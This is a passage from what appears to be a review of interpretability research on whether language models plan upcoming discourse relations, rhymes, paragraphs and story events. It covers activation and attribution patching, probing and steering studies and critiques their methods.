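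In one respect, Bhattacharyya and Wein came closer to testing for a plan. In "He slept well last night, yet he was ___ to run this morning", their probe at "yet" reads a state that Llama computed before it reached the rest of the clause. A correct prediction of "unable" there anticipates how the sentence will turn out. But "yet" has already told the model that a contrast is coming, so the probe anticipates only the content of that contrast. The prompt also limits the answer to one of two words, and the gap is only a few tokens ahead.

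The same data could also test whether a decoder anticipates the relation itself, if the probe received only the states or attention weights for the first span. Eichin and colleagues tried leaving out the weights between the spans but kept those inside the second span, where a connective may already reveal the relation.

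## Interventions on how models process relations

Probes cannot show whether a model uses the information they detect, so researchers also intervene on its internal values. Two recent studies have done this for discourse relations, both with prompts that contain the connective.

### Swapping "so" and "but"

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, give the example "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is hungry, but". After "so", the sensible continuation is "he goes to the canteen". After "but", it is "the canteen is closed". Activation patching can find the parts of the model that carry this difference:

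1. Run the model on the "so" version and save its internal values.
2. Run it on the "but" version and measure how strongly it prefers one continuation to the other, usually as the difference between their next-token scores.
3. Run the "but" version again, replacing one internal value with the saved value from the "so" run.
4. Measure the preference again. If it has moved towards "he goes to the canteen", the replaced value affects the choice.

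The direction of the swap determines what it tests. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, putting "so" values into the "but" run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the "so" answer, while putting "but" values into the "so" run tests whether the original values were necessary for it. If either of two components can produce the "so" answer alone, replacing one of them in the "so" run doesn't change the answer, because the other still produces it. If the "so" answer requires both components, restoring only one in the "but" run doesn't change the answer either.

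In both directions, a swap reveals only the parts of the model that respond differently to the two prompts. One part may link hunger with canteens, but if it produces the same values in both runs, swapping them has no effect. The method therefore can't find everything the model needs to continue the sentence sensibly.

Activation patching is also slow, because each replaced value needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all the swaps from one run on each prompt and one backward pass, a calculation of how sensitive the preference is to every internal value. The estimate for a value *z* is

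$$\text{effect} \approx (z_{\text{so}} - z_{\text{but}}) \cdot \nabla_z L$$

where *L* is the preference for the "so" answer and ∇<sub>*z*</sub>*L* is its slope in the "but" run. Suppose *z* is a single number that is 1 in the "but" run and 3 in the "so" run, and the preference initially rises by 0.5 for each unit of *z*. The estimated effect is then 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the slope falls steadily to 0.1 on the way from 1 to 3, the true effect is only 0.6.

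Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calculates that the shortcut is about 30,000 times faster for testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He recommends it for finding candidates to check with real swaps. The shortcut works reasonably well for small parts of the model, such as the output of one head, but badly for whole hidden states. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to a swap. They correct for the changing slope with one more backward pass, which would give the right answer, 0.6, in the example.

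### Circuits for thirteen relations

Miao and Kan turned this kind of pair into a task. The prompt lists two endings, then gives the first span and a connective, and the model has to choose the ending that fits. They built 27,754 items from four sources: 11,843 from the PDTB, 5,253 from GUM's PDTB-style layer, 6,805 from GUM's RST trees and 3,853 from SDRT annotations of the STAC game chats. The first span and one ending come from the corpus. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the other ending to fit a different connective. One of the researchers checked 40 items and found them all valid.

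Miao and Kan studied GPT-2 medium, which could not do the task at first. Even after training on the format, it chose correctly 46 per cent of the time with the original connectives and 58 per cent with the replacements, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then fine-tuned it on half of the PDTB items, which raised both figures to 80 per cent.

For each of 13 PDTB relations, they used attribution patching to rank the connections between the model's components. They then replaced the values on the highest-ranked connections with values from the original run and measured how far the original answer came back. Researchers call such a set of connections a circuit, and its score here is its faithfulness:

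$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}}$$

The numerator is the preference for the original ending after the swaps, and the denominator is the full model's preference when given the original connective. The final score comes from real swaps, so errors in the ranking could lead to a worse circuit but could not inflate its score.

About 200 connections, or 0.2 per cent of the total, reached an average faithfulness of around 90 per cent. The same number of randomly chosen connections reached almost zero. A circuit for an unrelated task reached about 50 per cent. In that task the model reads "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" and has to supply "John".

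The difference between 90 and 50 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because faithfulness starts at about −93 per cent. Before any swaps, the model prefers the wrong ending. Its average margin was 7.07 for the original ending after the original connective and 6.59 for the other ending after the replacement. On these averages, a circuit that scores 50 per cent has reversed the model's choice and covered about 74 per cent of the distance to full recovery, while one that scores 90 per cent has covered about 95 per cent. Much of the effect may therefore pass through general-purpose components. For example, both tasks involve repeating something from earlier in the prompt, which may be why a circuit for choosing names does so well.

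The advantage of the discourse circuits was larger for contrasts and causes, which often matter in arguments. The name circuit did about as well or better for Conjunction and Equivalence.

Circuits for different relations had 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections in common, so about half of each circuit is not specific to its relation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give another reason for caution. They studied six non-discourse tasks and found circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. With one common method, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Miao and Kan's circuits may be more specific, since they consist of individual connections and share only about 20 of them with the name circuit. Disabling a discourse circuit and checking whether the model can still do other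 tasks would be a good test.

### Transfer to RST and SDRT

Miao and Kan also applied the PDTB circuits to the other datasets. With about 200 connections, these circuits restored nearly as much of the original answer as circuits derived from those datasets. SDRT was the hardest case, where faithfulness was only about 50 per cent with 100 connections. Miao and Kan suggest that language models may have a shared representation of discourse relations across frameworks.

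Their mapping of the labels weakens this conclusion. To make items from the RST trees, they matched 17 RST relations to 9 PDTB relations and used the PDTB connectives. Evidence, Motivation, Justify and Cause all became Reason, with the connective "because". The transfer therefore shows that the model processes the same connectives through much the same internal connections in news, in GUM's other genres and, less reliably, in game chat. It does not show that the model distinguishes Evidence from Cause, which an argument about the bridge would require. It also shows nothing about trees, because every item has only two spans.

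In one small experiment, Miao and Kan left out the connective and used 100 machine-written sentence pairs whose relation was ambiguous. "Girls like math. Boys like sports", for example, could be a contrast or a comparison of two similar facts. They disrupted each circuit by inserting values from an unrelated sentence and observed how quickly the model's prediction moved towards that sentence. Disrupting about 50 connections from the circuits for contrasts produced the full effect. Equivalence required about 100, and disrupting the Conjunction circuit did little. This is the closest they come to testing which relation the model favours when the text leaves it open. They interpret the result as a possible bias towards contrast, but the circuits for contrasts may contain connections that matter for predicting any next sentence, whatever its relation to the previous one.

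### Following the connective through the layers

Bhattacharyya and Wein also patched Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on their "able" or "unable" task, which both models could do without fine-tuning. They patched only sentences that the model had completed correctly. The "so" and "yet" sentences in each pair have the same number of words, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Llama has 32 layers. In the early to middle ones, swapping the output of an attention step or a whole layer at "so" or "yet" could reverse the answer. At the last token of the prompt, early swaps had little effect, but swaps around layer 15 reversed the answer. Swapping the output of the feed-forward steps had little effect at either position.

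One would expect this pattern if the model first processes the connective where it occurs and then carries the result to the position where it answers. Changing the state at the connective would no longer affect the answer once attention has passed the information on.

Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that swaps in the higher layers cannot reverse the model's decision because those layers mostly pass on a decision already made. This can be true of swapping the output of a single attention step, which contributes only part of the hidden state. But swapping the whole hidden state at the last token of the final layer must produce the other sentence's answer, because the model computes its answer from that state alone.

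Another comparison in the same paper keeps the connective and changes the first clause, such as from "She breaks rules, yet" to "She did not break rules, yet". Swapping the states at "yet" again affected the answer in a similar range of layers. The word is the same in both sentences, so its state must also carry information about the first clause, which the model uses a few words later. This is some evidence that a state influences upcoming content, though "yet" has already determined the relation.

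The evidence for a fixed circuit is weaker. Bhattacharyya and Wein ranked connections with a version of attribution patching that averages the slope over several points between the two runs, and kept the top 1,000. When they added worked examples to the prompt, 51 per cent of these connections stayed the same, which they take as a sign of a stable core. For verbs with a negative sense, such as "breaks rules", only 33.9 per cent stayed the same. With the prompt format fixed, positive and negative verbs shared 60.8 per cent of their connections without examples and 79.4 per cent with them. The top connections therefore depended more on the prompt format than on the kind of verb.

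Some layers also favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push Llama towards "unable", and those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 towards "able". A swap that changes the answer in one direction may do so partly by changing the strength of this bias, so testing both directions is important.

### Why these swaps cannot reveal a plan

Together, the two studies show that a relation signalled in the text affects the continuation through parts of the model that researchers can locate and change, which probes of recognition cannot establish. But the connective already specifies the relation, so the experiments do not show the model choosing one.

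Swapping states from before the connective could not have shown whether the model had already made a choice. The "so" and "but" prompts are identical up to the connective, and a decoder produces identical states from identical text. Replacing the state at "hungry" in one run with the state at "hungry" in the other therefore changes nothing. The same is true of "The city should close the old bridge because" and "The city should close the old bridge although". Even if the state at "bridge" already made a reason more likely to follow, swapping it between these two prompts would not reveal that.

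Miao and Kan's prompt also lists both endings before the first span, so the model has read all the relevant text before it reaches the connective and only has to pick an ending. In free writing, a model could follow the claim about the bridge with a reason, a concession, a condition or something else, and would also have to generate the content.

The constructed sentences may also offer shortcuts. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to make the relation as obvious as possible and to try using negation or other signs of contrast in endings for contrastive connectives. The fine-tuned model could have learned to choose the more negative ending after "but" without inferring how a closed canteen affects Bob. They found similar results with 65 human-written endings, but the paper's first author wrote them and knew their purpose.

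A model can also solve Bhattacharyya and Wein's task without following an argument, by counting "yet", "not" and verbs with a negative sense. The answer is "able" if the total is even and "unable" if it is odd.

GPT-2 medium, released in 2019, scored close to chance before fine-tuning on the task, so its circuits may be partly a product of that training rather than something it used in ordinary writing. Miao and Kan obtained similar results with the somewhat larger GPT-2 large, which needed fewer connections. Neither study tested a model close in size to today's best ones.

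### Interventions before "wait" and "but"

No published study appears to have changed a model's state before the connective and checked which annotated discourse relation follows. Ma and Rui made comparable swaps for rhymes, and others have tried to steer events in stories. The closest work concerns reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before giving a final answer. These models often propose an answer, write "Wait" or "But", and then check or revise it.

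Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model at the token just before "wait". They broke these states down into 32,768 features, each a direction in the space of possible states, and used attribution patching to find the ones that made "wait" more or less likely. They then added individual features to the model's states as it continued one sample solution. Some features made the model start again from an earlier step or express uncertainty. Others only made it repeat "wait", so a feature can influence the marker without influencing the reasoning.

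Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, examined earlier positions in the same reasoning model's text. They averaged the model's states 8 to 13 tokens before it began to backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence, and subtracted its average state across the reasoning text. Adding the resulting vector made the model backtrack more often, and worked better than a vector taken from the point where backtracking began. A version computed from the model before its reasoning training had a similar effect, even though it did not directly raise the score of "wait" or "but".

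This suggests that the vector represents something more abstract than the next word. But Ward and colleagues added it throughout the generated text, not just at the earlier positions, so the experiment does not show that the model had a plan to backtrack 8 to 13 tokens before it did so. They also found the vector's direction in many other contexts, and its strength did not reliably predict when the model would backtrack.

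Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, intervened at a more precise point, the last token of a sentence proposing an answer, before any "Wait" or "But". They found these sentences for three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters and added a prompt after each one asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They used the difference between each model's average states for high and low ratings as a direction for confidence. They then moved the model's state at the last token of a proposal along that direction.

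Steering models towards low confidence along the confidence direction raised the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or similar by 36 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. Steering them towards high confidence lowered it by 22 to 34 points. The confidence direction was nearly unrelated to one that Cheng and colleagues derived from the difference between final answers and answers the model went on to reconsider. In one model, the words most closely associated with the confidence direction included "questionable" and "flawless", while the other direction was associated with words like "However" and "But". The confidence direction therefore seems to do more than promote a particular connective.

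The effect also extended beyond the next word. Steering only the last token of a proposal towards high confidence made the models more likely to finish reasoning within 128 tokens. Adding a confident sentence to the text increased that likelihood even more, so ordinary text can have the same influence. When Cheng and colleagues kept steering as the model wrote, higher confidence shortened the remaining reasoning by an average of 1,323 tokens after an answer that the model would normally have reconsidered. Lower confidence lengthened it by 2,511 tokens.

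Of these experiments, this one comes closest to changing what a model chooses to do next in its own text. A "But" after a proposed answer often introduces an objection, as it might after the claim about the bridge. However, the labels do not distinguish an objection from a fresh calculation or a check, and the model's main choice is whether to continue reasoning at all. Cheng and colleagues also caution that steering a model along a direction does not prove that the model normally uses that direction to the same extent. Even if it does, low confidence could make an objection more likely without the model's state containing any information about what the objection will be.

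## What models' states reveal about text not yet written

Cheng and colleagues changed whether a reasoning model reconsiders an answer by steering its confidence, but this does not show how much of the coming text the model's state already reflects. Other researchers have tried to measure that, for targets ranging from the next few words to the outline of a document. None of them used discourse annotation, so their results cannot show whether a model anticipates the relations Evidence or Concession. They do show how far in advance other kinds of information appear in a model's state, and how a probe can overstate that distance.

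### Preparation or by-product

In 2024, Wu and colleagues proposed two explanations for why a model's state contains information about later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something now because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In breadcrumbs, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones. At the end of "The city should close the old bridge", for example, a feature that marks the sentence as a debatable claim would make "Its" or "Because" more likely as the next word. That feature would also be useful two sentences later, when the text is still giving reasons.

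Ordinary training encourages both. When a model predicts a token badly, training adjusts the computation at that position and at the earlier positions that fed into it. Wu and colleagues removed the adjustment to earlier positions and called the result myopic training. Later positions can still read earlier states, but training never changes those states to improve later predictions. If pre-caching matters, a myopic model should predict text less well than an ordinary one.

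They first checked this on an artificial task. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x<sub>n</sub>* and a switch *z<sub>n</sub>* that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The answer is the current number when the switch is off and a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number therefore isn't needed for the current answer but may be needed later, and a small model cannot easily compute ten sines at once. Models with ordinary training learned to compute each sine as soon as they read the number, and their error was below .1. Myopic models had errors between .97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the error from always answering zero.

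On ordinary text, myopic training made little difference. A model with GPT-2's design reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training (lower is better). A version that could not use earlier tokens reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. But all the training passages were 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not have detected preparation for the next paragraph.

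*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), a later study of Gemma 2, also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. It trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and the maps relied more on features that help with the immediate prediction than on pre-cached features.

Neither result rules out discourse plans, because the two explanations concern why training produced the information, not whether the model uses it. If changing the debatable-claim feature changed the argument that followed, the feature would be part of a discourse plan in the sense used here, even if it began as a breadcrumb.

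### The next few words

Exact words quickly become hard to predict. Ma and Rui had three models continue passages of ordinary text and trained linear probes to predict the token a fixed distance ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, the probes for every layer of every model did no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies.

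Predicting the exact token is difficult, however. The probes learned from roughly 100,000 positions and had to choose among more than 100,000 possible tokens. Two passages that both give a reason may have different words at the eighth position. A relation has perhaps 17 possible labels, and it could be predictable at a distance where the exact word is not.

Grammar sometimes forces a model to prepare for a particular word. In one task, Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

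To find out how models choose between "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen decomposed the models' activations into features and looked for any that represented the coming noun. Features for "accountant" were already active before the model produced the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. The effect was much weaker when the researchers stopped the noun features from influencing other features, so most of it seems to pass through intermediate features that promote "an".

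This satisfies both of their conditions for planning, although the horizon is only two tokens. The closest equivalent in discourse might be "There are two reasons", which a model has to write before it gives either reason. Another of their tasks suggests how such planning could fail. After reading that there were five dogs and four went away, small models wrote "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number, but it did not affect their choice of verb. A model could similarly write "There are two reasons" and then give three.

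A single model may prepare for some words and not others. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* examined programs written by Gemma 2 2B. In one program, the model was about to write a comma after "sorted(marks" and then specify sorting by the second item. Suppressing a feature for the "1" that would later identify that item made the model close the bracket instead. For other tokens, the study found only features that mattered immediately before the model wrote them.

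### Rhymes

In rhyming couplets, probes can predict a word most of a line before the model writes it. Given "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. Their probes on ordinary text had failed at that distance, but probes at the line break predicted the rhyming word well. In the Gemma 3 family, the advantage of these probes over probes at the first word of the new line rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, the advantage was clear only in the largest models.

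Ma and Rui also used activation patching, replacing the state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, though with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 78 per cent. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B it almost never worked, even though probes could read the rhyme at the line break. Swapping the state at the last word of the first line, "fright", did work in those models. They apparently kept taking the rhyme from that word and did not use the copy at the line break, which Ma and Rui call planning-compatible but not causally active.

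In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break. Swaps at the last word are effective up to about layer 30, after which swaps at the line break are effective instead. Five attention heads carry most of this information. Patching only the route through these heads produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state.

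In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) proposed separate measures for the two parts of planning that Hanna and Ameisen also require. Forward planning concerns the later word, and backward planning concerns the words leading up to it. The study covered 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

To test forward planning, they averaged the model's states at the end of lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the state at a single token in a new couplet. In most models, steering at the last word of the first line produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Steering could also change the words leading up to the rhyme, as when "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

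To measure backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. If the model had written the second line to lead up to its rhyme, that rhyme should still appear more often than chance, and it did in every model tested. They conclude that implicit planning is universal, at least in models with 1 billion or more parameters.

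Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious. Steering Qwen3 14B towards a new rhyme worked about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. They count this as forward planning. They then removed the last word from both the steered line and the original, and had the model continue each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line. Steering had changed the words before the rhyme, but those changes did not clearly help the model reach it.

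Differences between the measures probably explain much of this disagreement. Maar and colleagues' chance level is the average rate of other rhymes, and a shared topic could push the score above it. A line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so the next line may end in "light" without any planning. Hanna and Ameisen's comparison is stricter, although strong steering could hide a small contribution from the words in between. Steering at the last word is also close to changing the word the model has to rhyme with. A model that used that word only at the end of the second line would switch rhymes too, so changes in the middle of the line are better evidence of planning.

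Some models improvise rather than plan ahead. Given a line ending in "grab it", Gemma 2 2B completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, its features for "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Researchers at Anthropic had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given the same first line, represented "rabbit" before it began the second, and that suppressing this representation changed the second line.

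### Paragraphs and outlines

Pochinkov and colleagues looked in a model's states at paragraph breaks for information about the whole next paragraph. They generated up to a million texts with Llama 3.2 3B and saved its states at the breaks. They then used two decoders to predict the next paragraph from a saved state.

The continuation decoder gives a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a start marker and a paragraph break. It replaces the states at the break with the saved ones and lets the model generate text. This needs no training, because the model itself turns the states into text.

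The autoencoder decoder uses SONAR, a separate system that can compress a passage into 1,024 numbers and turn them back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the next paragraph's numbers from the saved state. SONAR then turns the predicted numbers into text.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared the results with the paragraph that Llama had written. The similarity score in the table comes from an embedding model, which represents each text as a vector. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction. The other columns give GPT-4o-mini's ratings where the researchers reported them.

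| Source of the guess | Similarity | At least a related subject | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank context (random baseline) | .20 | 4% | – |
| Continuation decoder | .43 | 43% | 15% |
| Autoencoder decoder | .55 | 76% | 3% |
| First five tokens of the paragraph | .50 | – | 17% |
| All the preceding text | .82 | 99% | 79% |

The autoencoder decoder usually recovers the general subject but rarely the details, while the continuation decoder often misses the subject but is more likely to recover details. Both get similarity scores close to what the model achieves when it is given only the paragraph's first five tokens.

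Neither low baseline shows how much of this is specific to the next paragraph. The saved state comes after the request and every earlier paragraph, while the blank-context model is given none of them. In an article about bridges, a decoder that recovered only the word "bridges" would easily beat the blank-context model. The previous paragraph would have been a more informative comparison. The last row shows that the model can infer much more from the text than either decoder recovers from the state at the break.

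Results for whole documents were weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues had a larger model summarise each text as an outline, then trained a linear map to predict that outline from a small model's state just after the request. The predicted outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54 per cent of cases, but shared even minimal detail in only 24 per cent. The subject could have come straight from the request, which usually gave a title and a vague list of topics. They conclude that the small model either does not plan at the scale of an outline or does so in a form that a linear map cannot recover.

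Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when information about the next paragraph appears in the model's states. They had Gemma 2 9B write pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain and then Mayan architecture, and applied the continuation decoder to its states at each token near the paragraph break. Averaged over 20 pairs, similarity to the second topic was .12 before the break, .48 at the break and .65 after it. They describe the model as relatively myopic.

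The jump is large, but it is limited evidence of planning. A decoder that continues the text from the middle of a sentence will naturally finish that sentence, so information about the next paragraph could be present without appearing in the decoder's output. The researchers had also fixed the topics in advance, so the rise at the break may show when the model retrieves the next topic rather than when it chooses one. By the time the score reaches .65, the model has begun the new paragraph, so part of that score comes from recognizing the topic in text already written.

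### Whole responses

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of an entire response from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The properties were the response's length, the number of reasoning steps in a solution, which animal the model would add to a story, which option it would choose after an explanation, whether an answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a factual claim would be right.

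For chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones, and the other predictions were better than guessing. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal task with Llama 3 8B, their probes scored between 60 and 70 per cent in almost every layer, while guessing among the four equally common answers would score 25 per cent. Dong and colleagues' probes also did better than guessing on datasets they had not been trained on, and larger models within a family gave better results.

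Dong and colleagues compared the length probes with guessing and with the models' own estimates. For models without chat training, the models' estimates barely correlated with the length of the text they wrote. Chat models' estimates were slightly better, but far worse than the probes'. Dong and colleagues infer that models encode more about their plans than they can report.

A simpler explanation is that the probe learned from many examples of the model's answer lengths, whereas the model had at most a few. A predictor trained on the wording of the questions might also have beaten the model's estimates. Any writer would probably give a fairly long answer to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?", and a mathematics problem with many parts needs many steps. Comparing the probe with guessing and with the model's own predictions does not show how much can be predicted from the prompt's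 wording. Being able to predict correctness is even weaker evidence of planning, because a model does not plan to get a hard question wrong.

The animal is a better target, since the prompt leaves the choice open. To test whether the information at the prompt's last token affects the story, Hanna and Ameisen took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced every layer's state at the first prompt's last token with the state from the second. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and usually the animal did not change. Most of the sentence before the animal would also have suited other species, as in "a small, curious fox", so it showed little sign that the model had prepared for a particular animal.

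This is good evidence that the last token alone does not determine the choice. It does not rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the swap left the states for the rest of the prompt in place, and the model could still use them when it reached the animal.

Dong and colleagues also followed two of the properties through the response. Accuracy was high at first, dropped in the middle and rose again near the end, which they interpreted as a global plan, then local writing, then a return to the plan. But they reused probes trained on the end of the prompt, so the dip may just mean that the model represents the same information differently while writing.

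### Long chains of reasoning

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) probed models' states during reasoning that often ran to thousands of tokens, and tried to predict the final answer from them. They studied Qwen3 32B and a smaller model they had trained on their 12 tasks.

One task is to decide whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a sequence. As the smaller model counted through the sequence, the probe gave the correct answer an average probability of .49, .51 and .51 at the fourth-, third- and second-last digits. After the last digit, it was .97. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so the answer was settled before the reasoning began, but the probe could not detect it in the model's states until the counting was done.

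On questions about common sense or general knowledge, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. In almost every task, however, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it skipped the reasoning. Xu and colleagues conclude that the early signal is a rough impression of the answer rather than the result of a planned chain of steps.

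Their attempt to predict the length of the reasoning bears directly on Dong and colleagues' results. It worked well for the counting task, where a longer sequence takes longer to count, but badly for a task about paths through a network, where the number of steps depends on a route the model has yet to find. A probe can therefore predict length from the size of the problem, even if the model's state contains nothing about the steps.

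### Why the horizons differ

Part of the variation reflects real differences between tasks. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compared several with the same method, which does not involve training a probe to predict labels. They trained a network to compress a group of hidden states into one of a limited number of codes. They then measured how much the code *A* for states before the output reveals about the code *B* for states at a later position, using mutual information:

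$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

The information shared between the codes is zero if they are unrelated, and 1 bit if there are two equally common codes that always match. In tasks with an artificial grammar, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. In path-finding tasks, where an early wrong turn can ruin the route, the states also contained information about tokens further ahead. Training models to predict several tokens at once made them only slightly less short-sighted.

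Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare amounts only within a setting and do not treat them as absolute planning scores. The measure also doesn't show what the codes have in common, which in an essay about a bridge might be the argument or only the topic.

The choice of target matters as much as the task. A probe can predict a rhyme eight tokens ahead but not an ordinary word, partly because rhyming narrows the options so much. Position also matters, since a model may gather information about what comes next at a line or paragraph break, and a test that sampled only the middle of sentences could miss it. Larger models usually do better within a family, but size alone is not enough, since patching the line break worked in a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and failed in a Llama model with 70 billion.

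It especially matters whether the prompt already fixes the answer, which it can do in ways that have opposite effects on a probe. The first line of a couplet fixes the rhyme, which the model can look up at any time, while the sequence of digits fixes the result of the count, which the model has to work out. Suppose a user asks for an argument for closing the bridge and tells the model to mention the cracked supports and the new tunnel. A probe that finds both reasons at the end of unit 1 may only be detecting the request. If the user asks only whether the bridge should close, finding the same reasons there would be much stronger evidence that the model had chosen them in advance.

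### What a topic or a length leaves out

A topic is a property of one passage and length is a property of a whole response, but a rhetorical relation depends on two passages, so a paragraph can have the right topic and still play the wrong part in an argument. Events in a story also depend on other passages, because they have to fit what happened earlier.

After "The city should close the old bridge", a model might write "Its supports are cracked" or "Admittedly, repairing the cracked supports would be cheap." The two sentences have almost the same topic, but the first is Evidence for closing the bridge and the second is a Concession to people who want to keep it. Pochinkov and colleagues rated decoded paragraphs on subject, named entities, details, terminology and tone, among other things, but not on whether a paragraph supported or opposed the one before it. A decoder could therefore predict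 one of these sentences when the model wrote the other and still score well.

The same relation can also occur with different topics. The cracked supports and the tunnel have little in common except that both are reasons to close the bridge. A probe that has learned to recognise upcoming evidence should work for both, and for arguments about schools or taxes. But topic and relation are correlated. Cracked supports are rarely a reason to keep a bridge open, so a probe that detected only the upcoming topic would often get the relation right too.

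## Predicting the next events in a story

A probe for upcoming structure needs a target that does not depend on the topic. For fiction, Jung and colleagues chose the kind of change each coming event would bring, regardless of the plot. They used their own labels rather than a discourse scheme like RST, but their study appears to come closer than any other published work to testing whether a model's state predicts annotated structure in text it has not yet written.

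### Labelling the stories

The researchers prompted four models with "Write a long story" and kept 500 stories from each. The models were versions of OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral with 24 to 32 billion parameters. While each model wrote, the researchers saved its hidden states at the ends of sentences.

GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then read each finished story and picked out the main events, ignoring description and minor actions. It gave every event at least one of three labels:

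- Internal, for a change within a character, such as a decision or a realisation
- Social, for a change between characters, such as a new alliance or a loss of status
- World-state, for a change in the physical world, such as who has an object or where someone is

In the instructions' example, "Marren discovered the hidden key and took it with her" is one event with two labels, Internal and World-state. The 2,000 stories contained 23,355 events, or nearly 12 each. About 58 per cent were labelled World-state, 55 per cent Internal and 26 per cent Social.

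The probes read the model's state at the last token of an event and predict the labels of the next event, the one after that, and so on. If Marren next quarrels with her brother about the key, the correct prediction for Social at the end of "took it with her" is yes at a horizon of one event. The average gap between events is 344 characters, or roughly 60 words, so the next event is usually much further ahead than the rhyme in a couplet.

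Three people checked the labels on 30 of OLMo's stories. They judged 270 passages that GPT-6 Sol had marked as events, mixed with 138 other passages, without knowing which were which. A majority accepted 91.9 per cent of the marked passages as events, compared with 5 per cent of the passages of plain description and 29 per cent of the passages with minor actions. For the 175 events that all three accepted, agreement between GPT-6 Sol's labels and the majority's, measured by kappa, was .628 for Internal, .764 for Social and .849 for World-state.

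The human annotators agreed less well with one another, with kappas from .55 to .59. These are close to the kappas for relation labels in the 1999 RST study, even though the annotators here only answered yes or no and only the clearest events counted. Event types may therefore be no easier to judge than rhetorical relations.

A prediction horizon counted in events also depends on which events the annotator picks. When GPT-6 Sol annotated the same 30 stories three times, the F1 score between runs was .71 for exactly matching events and .84 for overlapping ones. If one run includes the next event and another leaves it out, the event after it is two events ahead in the first run but only one ahead in the other.

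### How far ahead the probes could see

Jung and colleagues trained the probes on 300 stories per model, used 100 to choose settings such as the layer, and tested on the remaining 100. They scored them by average precision. To compute it for Social events, one ranks all the test positions by the probability the probe gives to "Social". If *P* of them really precede a Social event, and the *k*-th of these has rank *r<sub>k</sub>*, then

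$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k=1}^{P}\frac{k}{r_k}$$

If two of five positions precede a Social event, and those two rank first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or .83. A predictor that gives every position the same probability scores the base rate, which is .4 here. In the study, each story has equal weight, however many events it contains.

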